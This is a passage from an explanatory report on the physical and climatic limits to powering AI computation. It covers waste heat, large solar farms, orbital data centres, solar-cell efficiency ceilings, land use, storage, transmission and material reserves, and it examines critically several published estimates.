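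For solar power, he imagines collecting 5 or 10% of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, or otherwise coming close to the energy use that Earth can sustain. He says that would give each person a million watts, enough to run 50,000 AIs if they were as efficient as brains. For eight billion people, that comes to 8 PW. If all of that were new heat, it would cause about 12 °C of warming with feedbacks. Generating it with panels covering all land would cause about 6 °C, and with panels at sea very little, so his figure is sustainable only if the panels are in the right places or something offsets their darkness. He also suggests that if heat turns out to be the limit, governments could allocate quotas for releasing it, much as they might for carbon emissions.

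### Simulations of giant solar farms

Climate models can include the winds, clouds and plants that the albedo calculation ignores. *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used EC-Earth 3, a model that links the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation. It compared the present climate with cases in which panels covered 20% or 50% of the Sahara, and kept carbon dioxide and land use elsewhere at 1990 levels.

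| | 20% of the Sahara | 50% of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 91 TW | 218 TW |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara | 0.1 mm a day | 0.4 mm a day |
| Global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The simple albedo calculation comes close to these global results. A fifth of the Sahara is about 0.36% of Earth's surface and receives roughly 250 watts of sunlight per square metre. If albedo falls by 0.21, as measured at the dryland site, the added heat averages 0.19 watts per square metre worldwide. With feedbacks, that implies 0.14 °C of warming, slightly less than the model's 0.16 °C.

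Both cases give about 1.8 °C of warming per petawatt of electricity, a little more than the 1.5 °C from a petawatt of new heat. So per watt delivered, Saharan solar power would warm the planet at least as much as a source that released only the heat of the electricity itself. It would still cause much less warming than a reactor, which releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

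The effects far from the desert may matter more than the global average. In these simulations, from *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), rainfall shifts, bringing drought to the Amazon, and extra heat flows towards the Arctic. Lu and colleagues also found more tropical cyclone activity near coasts. They left out Saharan dust, which reflects sunlight and fertilises the Amazon forest, so the remote effects could be larger than they calculated.

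Large solar farms could also reduce one another's output. Rain would bring plants, which in the 50% case could shade the panels and cut production from 218 to 189 TW. Lu and colleagues found that extra cloud would reduce solar generation in southern Europe, India, South-East Asia, eastern Australia and the western United States. pv magazine's *Covering Sahara desert with solar plants may increase cloud cover* (2024) explains that the darker desert heats the air above it, which rises and changes circulation well beyond North Africa. Scaling up one solar farm's output to the whole available area therefore overstates what many farms could produce together.

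In an earlier simulation, described in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara*, Li et al. also found that the desert became wetter. Darker ground and drag from wind turbines increased rainfall, especially in the neighbouring Sahel, and new vegetation then darkened the ground further and brought more rain. According to Physics World, the simulated wind and solar farms covered more than 9 million square kilometres and generated 79 TW from solar and 3 TW from wind. Lu and colleagues got more electricity than that from a fifth of the desert, so Li's team must have assumed much sparser or less efficient panels.

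Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of solar panels on global climate*, found the opposite in the desert itself. The panels cooled the regions around them by sending energy away as electricity. Using that electricity, mostly in cities, released the energy as heat, which offset the cooling. *Surprising study finds that solar energy can also cause climate change* (The Cullman Times, 2015) reports that the deserts cooled by about 2 °C and got 20% less rain. *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the cities warmed by more than 1 °C.

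Panel efficiency may explain why the desert warms in one model and cools in the other. Sand with an albedo of 0.38 absorbs 62% of the light. Panels that absorb 90% and convert 15% to electricity leave 75% as heat in the desert, which is more than the sand absorbed. If they convert 30%, they leave 60%, which is slightly less. In both cases the planet absorbs the same extra light, and more efficient panels only move more of the heat to wherever the electricity is used, which for large populations of AIs would be around data centres.

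### Reflecting the heat away

Making other surfaces more reflective could offset the extra heat absorbed by dark panels. If panels covered 1% of land, balancing them would require raising the albedo of an area half as large by 0.30. That area is about 750,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Turkey, so white roofs alone would probably not be enough. *Revisiting the climate impacts of cool roofs around the globe* (2016) describes the effect of white roofs on global climate as a matter of debate among researchers.

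Panels could also reflect some sunlight themselves. Ordinary silicon cells cannot use the longer infrared wavelengths, which carry about a fifth of the energy in sunlight, so a coating could reflect them without reducing the electricity generated. The coating would be less useful on the layered cells that reach the highest efficiencies, because those can use some of this light.

Reflecting sunlight high in the atmosphere, or shading Earth from orbit, could offset much more. Cancelling the 8 watts per square metre from panels on all land would mean blocking about 3.4% of incoming sunlight, and the panels would lose about the same share of their output. Freitas rejected orbiting sunscreens because he thought they would devastate photosynthesis. That objection is convincing for very large amounts of heat, since offsetting 28.5 PW of nuclear power would mean blocking nearly a quarter of all sunlight.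 It is less convincing at his own limit of 1 PW, which could be offset by blocking 0.8%.

Even with a small shade, regional climates and rainfall would still change, because the shade would cool mainly by day and in the tropics, while data centres release heat around the clock wherever they are. Someone would also have to maintain the shade for as long as the computers ran, because if it failed, the warming it had been offsetting would arrive within years. So reflection can raise the heat ceiling, especially for solar power, but only while the shade keeps working.

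### The 6.5-year countdown

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", adding to the nine limits that environmental scientists have proposed for the climate, biodiversity and other systems. They warn that accumulating heat will cross a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years.

They assume a limit of 1.5 °C of global warming and estimate that 0.3 °C remains. By their estimate, warming the climate by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds up to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. At that rate, the remaining 0.3 °C of warming would take 6.5 years.

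The countdown would be practically the same without AI. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that the imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and they call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". All the energy that people use releases 0.037 watts per square metre, less than 3% of the imbalance. The 18 GW that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 comes to 0.000035 watts per square metre, about one part in 39,000 of the imbalance. At that rate, AI would take 250,000 years to release 1.42 × 10^23 joules.

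Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which unrestrained AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. For heat alone to do this, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW from now until then, or 11 to 23 times humanity's primary energy use. The IEA forecasts that all data centres will use about 0.1 TW in 2030.

The countdown is unreliable even as a forecast of greenhouse warming. It implies that Earth is warming by nearly half a degree per decade, about twice the recent pace. Governments adopted the 1.5 °C limit as a target to reduce damage. The risks grow beyond it, but nobody has shown that the global ecosystem collapses there. Zhu and Zhu also treat heat as if it only accumulates, but a warmer Earth radiates more heat to space. A constant source of heat therefore raises the temperature only until it settles at a new level, which is why the limits earlier in this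 section are in watts, not joules.

For now, AI affects the climate mainly through carbon dioxide from the power plants that supply it, which keeps trapping heat long after the computation ends. To match the 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases through direct heat alone, AI would have to release about 1.4 PW of new heat, roughly 76,000 times the power AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This output is within the 1.1 to 3.2 PW that AI could use in the long run under Forethought's growth factors, so at that scale it would matter greatly whether the power came from nuclear reactors or solar panels.

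## The case that computing would outgrow Earth within decades

Nachtrieb and Smith argue that computing could reach the limits set by Earth's sunlight and heat within a human lifetime. They calculate that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 60 years. In about 67 years, the heat from that energy use would bring the planet to the boiling point of water. Computing would then have to expand into space or stop growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that wants to launch data-centre satellites, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

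### Why large limits arrive early

If demand grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it is the present demand multiplied by e^(rt). Setting this equal to a limit and solving for t gives:

t = k ÷ r, where k = ln(limit ÷ present demand)

Nachtrieb and Smith start from a world energy demand of 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW. The 173 PW of sunlight is about 8,600 times as much. The natural logarithm of 8,600 is 9.1, and dividing by 0.15 gives 60 years. Put another way, demand needs only 13 doublings to grow 8,600-fold, and at this rate each doubling takes 4.6 years. (The rate compounds continuously, so an r of 0.15 adds about 16% over a full year.)

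Because k is a logarithm, even enormous limits are not far away:

| Limit | k | Years at r = 0.15 | Years at r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 60 | 300 |
| "Kelvin limit", where the planet reaches 373 K | 10.0 | 67 | 330 |
| All deuterium in the oceans | 20.4–22.0 | 147 | 680 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 204 | 1,020 |

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors. The oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would run out in 147 years.

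A tenfold error in the limit changes the date by only 15 years at this growth rate. If panels could deliver only a tenth of the sunlight to computers, the 60 years would shrink to 45. The argument therefore doesn't depend on precise values for panel efficiency or land area, but it does depend heavily on the growth rate and how long it lasts.

### What is growing by 15%

The calculation applies the 15% growth rate of data centres to a starting point of 20 TW, which is all the energy people use, including fuel for cars, furnaces and heating. By Nachtrieb and Smith's own figures, world energy use grew by only 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. Data centres used about 55 GW on average in 2025. At 15% growth, they would need 39 years to reach 20 TW and about 100 years to reach 173 PW.

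Nachtrieb and Smith justify the shortcut by assuming that AI will drive energy demand in the long run. In their more careful simulation, AI's demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%, and solar panels cover the planet's surface around 2100, about 15 years later than the formula gives.

The paper's starting figure for AI, 415 TWh, is the electricity that all data centres used in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. AI-focused centres use less, but their demand is growing faster. The IEA expects that demand to triple between 2025 and 2030, which gives an r of 0.22. In 2025 alone it rose by half, which gives an r of 0.41.

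| What grows | Starting power | r | Years to reach 173 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, at its historical rate | 20 TW | 0.021 | 424 |
| All energy, at the data-centre rate | 20 TW | 0.15 | 60 |
| All data centres | 55 GW | 0.15 | 100 |
| AI-focused centres, at the forecast rate | 18 GW | 0.22 | 73 |
| AI-focused centres, at the 2025 rate | 18 GW | 0.41 | 40 |

The paper's two simplifications partly cancel out, because it overestimates AI's initial demand and underestimates how fast that demand grows. "Within decades" fairly describes what would happen if AI's recent growth continued, but the last row extrapolates a single year's growth rate over forty years.

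### The starting temperature of the Kelvin limit

The Kelvin limit is the amount of heat from sources such as fusion that would raise Earth to 373 K, or 100 °C. Since radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, and Earth already absorbs 121 PW of sunlight, the paper's equation amounts to:

heat allowed = 121 PW × [(373 ÷ starting temperature)⁴ − 1]

A k of 10.0 corresponds to about 440 PW, which requires a starting temperature of 254 K. That is Earth's temperature as seen from space, while the ground is at 288 K. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the limit as the point where the *surface* reaches 373 K, so they combine a starting temperature for the whole planet with a final temperature for the ground. Starting from 288 K gives 220 PW, half as much.

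Halving the limit means reaching it only about five years sooner, in 62 years instead of 67. Even 220 PW is probably too high, because the equation holds the greenhouse effect constant. As the oceans approached boiling, the extra water vapour would trap much more heat.

The climate would become intolerable long before that. In the same calculation, new heat reaches Freitas's limit of 1 PW after 26 years. After 35 years it reaches 4 PW, which would eventually warm the planet by about 6 °C. These dates apply to fusion and other sources that add heat at the surface. Solar panels on Earth could never reach the Kelvin limit, because the planet intercepts only 173 PW of sunlight and already absorbs most of it.

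In the simulation, which leaves out this constraint, fusion meets growing energy demand until the oceans' deuterium runs out around 2200. By then, demand would be more than 400,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth, and the ground would have passed 100 °C decades earlier.

### Why growth might slow

Nachtrieb and Smith treat the growth rate as an input to their model, so nothing in the simulation can reduce it. In their discussion, they say growth might slow because of higher electricity prices, more efficient computers, a shift from training AI models to running them, or a shortage of human-written text to train on.

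The IEA reports that AI's total electricity use is still growing quickly, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. People are using AI more, and newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text reply.

Construction times and costs are more serious obstacles. According to the IEA's full report (2026), the wait is two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines, and five to ten for grid connections in many places. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers. At the lower price, 20 TW of data centres, which would use less than an eight-thousandth of Earth's sunlight, would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of the world's economic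 output.

The IEA's scenarios already include slower growth. In its fastest scenario, data centres use a little over 1,700 TWh in 2035, which is growth of about 13% a year from 2025. In its slowest, demand levels off at around 700 TWh, and t = k ÷ r would then give no date because r would be zero.

### Why automated industry could speed it up

These obstacles look very different if machines can do the building. Researchers at Forethought expect the industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers. Better-trained workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

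The Forethought researchers estimate that robots could at first double in number about once a year. One method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its equipment and buildings each year, so it could in principle duplicate them in about two years. Skilled AI management might shorten that to one year. The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would need to work to pay for its own construction, and also gives about a year.

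If energy use doubled at the same pace, it would grow from 20 TW to 173 PW in 13 years. The doublings would probably also get faster with experience. Data from other industries suggest that the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, the whole expansion would take less than six years, and the final doubling would take about three weeks. That is close to the 16-day minimum set by the energy needed to make solar panels.

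These figures are much less certain than the k/r arithmetic. Factories' annual output includes cars and food, which can't be turned into more factories, and one scarce component could slow everything else down. For the later stages, Forethought relies partly on fruit flies' ability to double their numbers in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines. It adds that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build.

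For comparison, the IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The gap between this and a yearly doubling comes mainly from different assumptions about whether robots can replace nearly all physical labour. If they can, 15% growth is slow. Otherwise, data centres are unlikely to sustain that rate for a century, because they would soon need a large share of the world's workers and factories.

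### Why orbit has its own energy budget

A square metre of solar panel facing the Sun in space receives 1,361 watts, about seven times the average at Earth's surface and more than five times the average in the Sahara. Satellites in a "dawn–dusk" orbit, which stays above the line between day and night, are in nearly constant sunlight and so need little energy storage. Most of the light they catch would have missed Earth, so it adds to the 173 PW that Earth intercepts.

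The computers' heat also leaves as infrared radiation without first warming the ground or air, although some of it still reaches Earth. A satellite 500 to 1,000 km up that radiated evenly in all directions would send a quarter to a third of its heat towards the planet. Turning the edges of its radiators towards Earth would reduce this share, and a higher orbit would reduce it further.

Low orbits would not postpone the limit for long. A solid ring of panels filling the space above the day–night line between 500 and 1,000 km would have about 18% of the area of Earth's disc and collect 31 PW. At 15% growth, demand would use up that extra power in about a year. To gain another factor of ten, people would have to build much farther out, and most of the remaining room is in orbits around the Sun.

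### Orbital plans in late 2026

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, the American regulator that assigns radio frequencies to satellites, to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company as calling them a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the whole output of its star.

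The FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data centres, on 25 November. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Szondy (2026) writes in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size. Astronomers object that they would spoil the night sky, and other critics worry about collisions and the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC ruled that harm to astronomy and the environment was outside its jurisdiction.

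*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites. On 1 October, Google launched a prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher, carrying four of its AI chips, to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, the satellite had returned its first AI response. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes this as the first from a data-centre chip of this type in orbit.

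Earth still has ample sunlight for computing, since AI-focused data centres use only about a ten-millionth of it. Companies are interested in orbit because electricity, grid connections and permission to build are scarce on the ground. Moving to orbit would avoid those shortages but not the shortage of chips. The IEA cites an estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, while SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has proposed launching 100 GW a year.

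### Radiators, mass and replacement

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes a proposal by Musk that assumes launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne. At 100 tonnes per flight, that would require about 27 launches a day. In October 2025, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Thirteen months later, Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, was still making test flights.

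Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne allows 10 kg for each kilowatt, including panels, chips, radiators and structure. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such systems are technically feasible but would need tens of kilograms per kilowatt, so Musk's figure is probably several times too high.

Cooling accounts for part of that mass. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. The design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) uses a 5 kg radiator, about 2 by 3 metres, to remove 2 kW. At that ratio, removing a megawatt takes 3,000 square metres of radiator, and the radiators make up a quarter of Musk's 10 kg. Hotter radiators can be smaller, because a surface at 350 K radiates nearly twice as much heat as one at 300 K, but the chips must be hotter still for heat to flow from them to the radiator.

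*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that each panel is its own radiator. This works because the chips can't release more energy than the panel absorbs. A flat plate that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, whether or not the energy passes through chips first. Heat from Earth would raise that a little. The proposed satellite, which nobody has built, would join thousands of these panels into a 16 MW array.

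Data must also travel to and from the ground. *Orbital Data Centers* treats the link's average capacity and cost as a separate limit on how useful the computers can be. Work that needs a lot of calculation but little data transfer suits orbit best.

Satellites also wear out, so a steady launch rate can support only a limited fleet. If each satellite lasted five years, launching 100 GW a year would sustain 500 GW. Musk has said there is a path to 1 TW a year, which would sustain 5 TW. That is more than the world's present electricity use, but only about 1/35,000 of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

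## How much sunlight could reach chips as electricity

Most of the sunlight that Earth intercepts could never power a chip on the ground, even with panels on every continent. Air and clouds stop nearly half of it. Panels on land miss whatever falls on the sea, turn perhaps a quarter of the rest into electricity, and lose some of that to dust and heat. Storage and power lines then take another third. Multiplying what survives each step gives the capture fraction:

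share reaching the surface × share of surface covered × panel efficiency × field losses × storage and transmission

If thin panels covered all land, about 2% of Earth's sunlight could reach chips as electricity (0.55 × 0.29 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.66). That is about ten thousand times what the world's present solar panels would supply if all their output went to computers.

### The thermodynamic ceiling

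No machine can turn all the energy in sunlight into electricity. Sunlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder, and electricity carries none. A converter has to get rid of the entropy by giving up some of the energy as waste heat. The most it can keep is called the Landsberg limit:

efficiency = 1 − (4/3)(T₀ ÷ T) + (1/3)(T₀ ÷ T)⁴

T is the temperature of the Sun's surface and T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. If T is 6,000 K and T₀ is 300 K, the limit is 93.3%, the figure Raizen, Barr and Helal (2026) use in *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource*. Colder surroundings raise the limit only slightly. In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) put it between about 90% and 95% for surroundings between 275 K and 375 K.

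The formula assumes that light arrives from every direction, as Wright (2023) points out in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, so it doesn't fit an ordinary solar panel. The Sun fills only a tiny patch of the sky, and a panel takes in light from that patch but radiates towards the whole sky. Mirrors or lenses could remove this mismatch by concentrating sunlight about 46,000 times, so that it reaches the panel from every direction. This works only for direct sunlight, because they cannot concentrate light that clouds have scattered.

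Even then, a converter made of ordinary materials sends some light back towards the Sun, which lowers its limit to 86.8%. Wright describes how to avoid this with optical circulators, which send returning light down a different path from the one it arrived on. Each circulator would pass the light to another engine at a slightly lower temperature, and a long enough chain would approach the Landsberg limit. He offers this chain, which nobody has built, as proof that the limit is approachable in principle.

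Raizen and colleagues propose a box whose mirrors admit visible light and reflect infrared. A black surface inside absorbs the light and re-emits it as infrared, which bounces around until a solar cell uses it. In their model, trapped light has a 1% chance of reaching the cell on each pass, and mirrors that reflect 99.9% of the light would let the cell use 91% of it. But the hot surface also emits a little visible light, which ordinary mirrors like these let out the same way they let sunlight in. For this reason, 86.8% seems a more realistic ceiling for the box than the 93.3% Raizen and colleagues hope to approach.

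The exact ceiling on panel efficiency has little effect on estimates of how much computing Earth could support. Even a ceiling of 93.3% is less than four times the 25% efficiency of a good present-day panel, so better panels cannot raise the total by a factor of ten.

### Why one layer wastes most of the light

In a solar cell, a photon (a particle of light) can free an electron in the semiconductor if it has a minimum energy called the band gap. Photons with less energy pass through, and any energy above the band gap becomes heat. A cell with a narrower band gap therefore absorbs more photons but gets less electrical energy from each. The cell must also emit some light.

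The Shockley–Queisser limit is the highest efficiency a solar cell with one layer, or "junction", can reach. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated it as 30% in 1961, using a simplified solar spectrum. *Photonic Design* (2013) gives 33.5%. Under fully concentrated sunlight, the limit rises to 40.7%, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017).

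Stacking layers with different band gaps reduces the waste. The top layer uses the most energetic photons and lets the others through to layers with narrower gaps. In *Radiative coupling the easy way*, Strandberg (2022) calculated the limits for two to six layers in ordinary sunlight. In *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit*, Lee (2026) calculated them for fully concentrated sunlight.

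| Layers | Limit in ordinary sunlight | Limit at full concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 45.7% | – |
| 3 | 51.6% | – |
| 5 | 57.7% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 59.6% | – |
| 50 | – | 84.5% |
| Unlimited | About 68% | 86.8% |

The wiring also differs between the two columns. Strandberg's layers are in series, so the layer that produces the least current limits the current through all of them, while each of Lee's layers has its own terminals. When Strandberg allowed for light leaking from each layer into the one below, the two-layer limit fell to 44.4% and the six-layer limit to 57.7%.

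Materials also limit efficiency. Lee studied semiconductors only a few atoms thick, which manufacturers could stack without matching their crystal structures. Their band gaps run from about 1.0 to 2.1 electronvolts, which leaves much of the infrared unused. Five such layers could reach 61.5% efficiency under fully concentrated sunlight, and fifty could reach only 63.4%.

Even six perfect layers in ordinary sunlight would just miss the 60% that the larger reading of Forethought's estimate requires.

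### The best panels of 2026

Silicon, which nearly all commercial panels use, has little room left to improve. *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer LONGi has converted 28.1% of sunlight to electricity with a large silicon cell and 26.4% with a full-sized module, the complete panel that people install. Modules are less efficient than cells because of the gaps between cells, the wiring and the front glass. The best modules on the market convert about 24.5%, and Clamons takes 20% as typical of recent solar farms.

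Larger gains are coming from tandem cells, which put a layer of perovskite on top of silicon. Perovskites are a family of crystals that are cheap to deposit as thin films. LONGi's record efficiency for tandem cells rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% by July 2026 (Ojha 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). A tandem module of 1.7 square metres has reached 29.4%. The record for any module that doesn't concentrate sunlight is 34.4%, but that module measures only 0.08 square metres and uses three layers of much costlier semiconductors.

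Perovskite cells without silicon would be lighter and need less energy to make, but they are hard to scale up. Perovskite has reached 28.0% efficiency in a cell of 0.05 square centimetres, smaller than a grain of rice. The same efficiency tables list a 0.72-square-metre perovskite module at 19.3%.

### Where the panels could go

Plants, plankton and solar panels leave nearly all of the sunlight at Earth's surface free for other uses. Clamons estimates that crops, managed forests and grazing land absorb 22 TW for photosynthesis, wild land plants 120 TW, and ocean plankton another 120 TW. Solar panels absorb 1.2 TW. These add up to about 260 TW. Correcting an error in how Clamons converted carbon to energy raises the total to 1.4 PW, which is still under 2% of the sunlight at the surface.

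The table below is based on area because the competition is over land rather than light. It assumes an average output of 40 watts per square metre, the figure for the thin-film design in the next part of this section.

| Surface | Area (million km²) | Output if fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sand, rock and salt flats | 28 | 1.1 PW |
| Pasture | 32 | 1.3 PW |
| Cropland | 16 | 0.6 PW |
| Forest | 40 | 1.6 PW |
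| Ice sheets and glaciers | 15 | 0.6 PW |
| Scrub, towns and fresh water | 18 | 0.7 PW |
| Ocean | 361 | 14 PW |

Bare ground has the fewest competing uses, and it alone could supply about 60 times the world's present primary energy use. The usual figure for deserts, about 50 million square kilometres, is larger than the area of bare ground because it includes scrub and polar ice. Much bare ground is far from people, water and existing power lines, but moving computers to the electricity is easier than moving cities.

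Some farmland could hold solar panels and still produce food. Clamons notes that many crops grow better with some shade, and that sheep do well among panels. Gaps between the panels would let light reach the plants, so this land would produce less electricity per square metre than the table assumes. Roofs, roads and car parks could also carry panels, but towns cover only about 1% of land.

Ice is a poor site for solar panels because polar winters bring months of darkness, snow buries panels, and dark panels on bright ice would add a lot of heat. At sea, panels would have to survive salt and storms. Covering most of the ocean would also starve the plankton at the base of nearly every marine food chain. Engineering could not prevent this, so the 14 PW listed for the ocean in the table is much less available than it appears.

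### Binder's minimal solar system

The figure of 40 watts per square metre comes from Damon Binder, who in 2026 designed the stripped-down solar power system with the fast doubling time mentioned earlier. He asked how little energy it would take to build a system that collects solar energy, stores it overnight and sends it to distant users. AI models helped him work out the details.

The panel is a plastic film similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it on flat ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two perovskite layers, each half a micrometre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. Moisture barriers and tough outer coatings protect them for one year. The film and its staples weigh about 100 grams per square metre.

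Binder assumes 25% efficiency and a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. He then multiplies by a performance ratio of 0.8 to allow for dust, resistance in the panel's wiring, differences in the colour of the light, and temperatures above the 25 °C at which laboratories test panels:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Over Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, that is 6 PW. Not all land is that sunny, and at the worldwide surface average of 186 watts per square metre the total would be 5.5 PW. The earlier figure of 8 PW for all land is higher because it is based on 30% efficiency after all losses, compared with 20% for Binder's panels.

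### Getting through the night

Data centres run around the clock, so their owners would have to store much of each day's solar output. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. These batteries return only 55% of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%, but need about ten times as much material to store the same amount. Storing energy by pumping water uphill is cheap, but there are too few suitable valleys.

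Computers can use some of the panels' output directly during the day, so only the electricity that goes through the battery loses 45%. Binder's figures imply that each delivered watt needs 35% more panel area with storage than without, so about 74% of the output reaches the user. That leaves 30 of the 40 watts per square metre.

Batteries sized to supply power overnight would not make up for weaker sunlight in winter. Far from the equator, solar output can fall severalfold between midsummer and midwinter, and storing summer electricity for six months would take far larger batteries. Companies could instead build surplus panels, transmit power from sunnier places, or run fewer computers in winter.

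Computers could also run only while the sun shines, which would avoid the need for storage, and work could move around the world with the daylight. But sunlight averages only a fifth of its midday peak of about 1,000 watts per square metre, so enough chips to use the whole peak would be idle most of the time. At current chip prices, batteries are the better choice.

### Distance, cables and cooling

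Binder's long-distance lines carry direct current through aluminium cables at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. A higher voltage needs less current to carry the same power, so less energy is lost as heat in the cables. His figures imply that about 10% is lost over 1,000 km and 31% over 3,000 km. A system with storage and a 1,000 km line therefore delivers 27 watts per square metre of panels. Supplying the 18 GW that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 would take about 680 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of Singapore.

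The lines also take more energy to build than the panels do. The table gives the energy needed to build the system, including storage, in megajoules per watt delivered.

| Part | No long line | 1,000 km | 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Cables, converters and lines | 0.07 | 0.57 | 2.06 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.90 | 2.45 |
| Energy payback time | 4.3 days | 10.4 days | 28.4 days |

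One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so recovering 0.90 megajoules takes 10.4 days. Putting data centres beside the panels would more than halve Binder's payback time and avoid the 10% loss.

Some of the electricity that reaches data centres goes to cooling. Gartner forecasts that cooling will use about a third of all data centres' electricity in 2026, although the most efficient large sites need only about a tenth for cooling and other overheads. Many sites cool by evaporating water, but this could not continue at a planetary scale. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 4 PW would take more than 50,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, which is more than all the world's rivers carry. Data centres running large populations of AIs would have to release their heat directly into air or seawater, which takes bigger radiators and more fans and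 pumps, especially in a hot desert.

### How fast it could grow, and what would run out

The 16-day minimum doubling time for Binder's system assumes factories that take less energy to build than today's. With present-day factories, he estimates about a month, not counting delays.

Materials would become scarce after only a few doublings. This table compares the amounts Binder's design needs with known reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today.

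| Material | Needed per PW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1.1 PW |

Binder rounds these to about 100 TW for caesium and iodine and about 1 PW for tin. His numbers appear to include the extra panels needed to offset storage and transmission losses. On that basis, panels on all land would deliver about 4 PW and need 3.5 billion tonnes of copper, over three times known reserves. Copper reserves would run out with little more than a quarter of the land covered, which contradicts his statement that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most land.

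Reserves are not a fixed limit, because seawater contains plenty of iodine, other perovskites could do without caesium, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. Recycling would matter more, because the film lasts only a year. Unless factories recovered its iodine, caesium and tin, the world would have to mine the same amount again every year.

### What nobody has demonstrated

Binder's 25% efficiency is plausible for a laboratory cell but not yet for a large sheet. The record for cells made of two perovskite layers is about 28%, and he expects modules to reach 22–25%. The largest single-layer perovskite module in pv magazine's list is 19.3% efficient, and nobody makes his two-layer film on a large scale.

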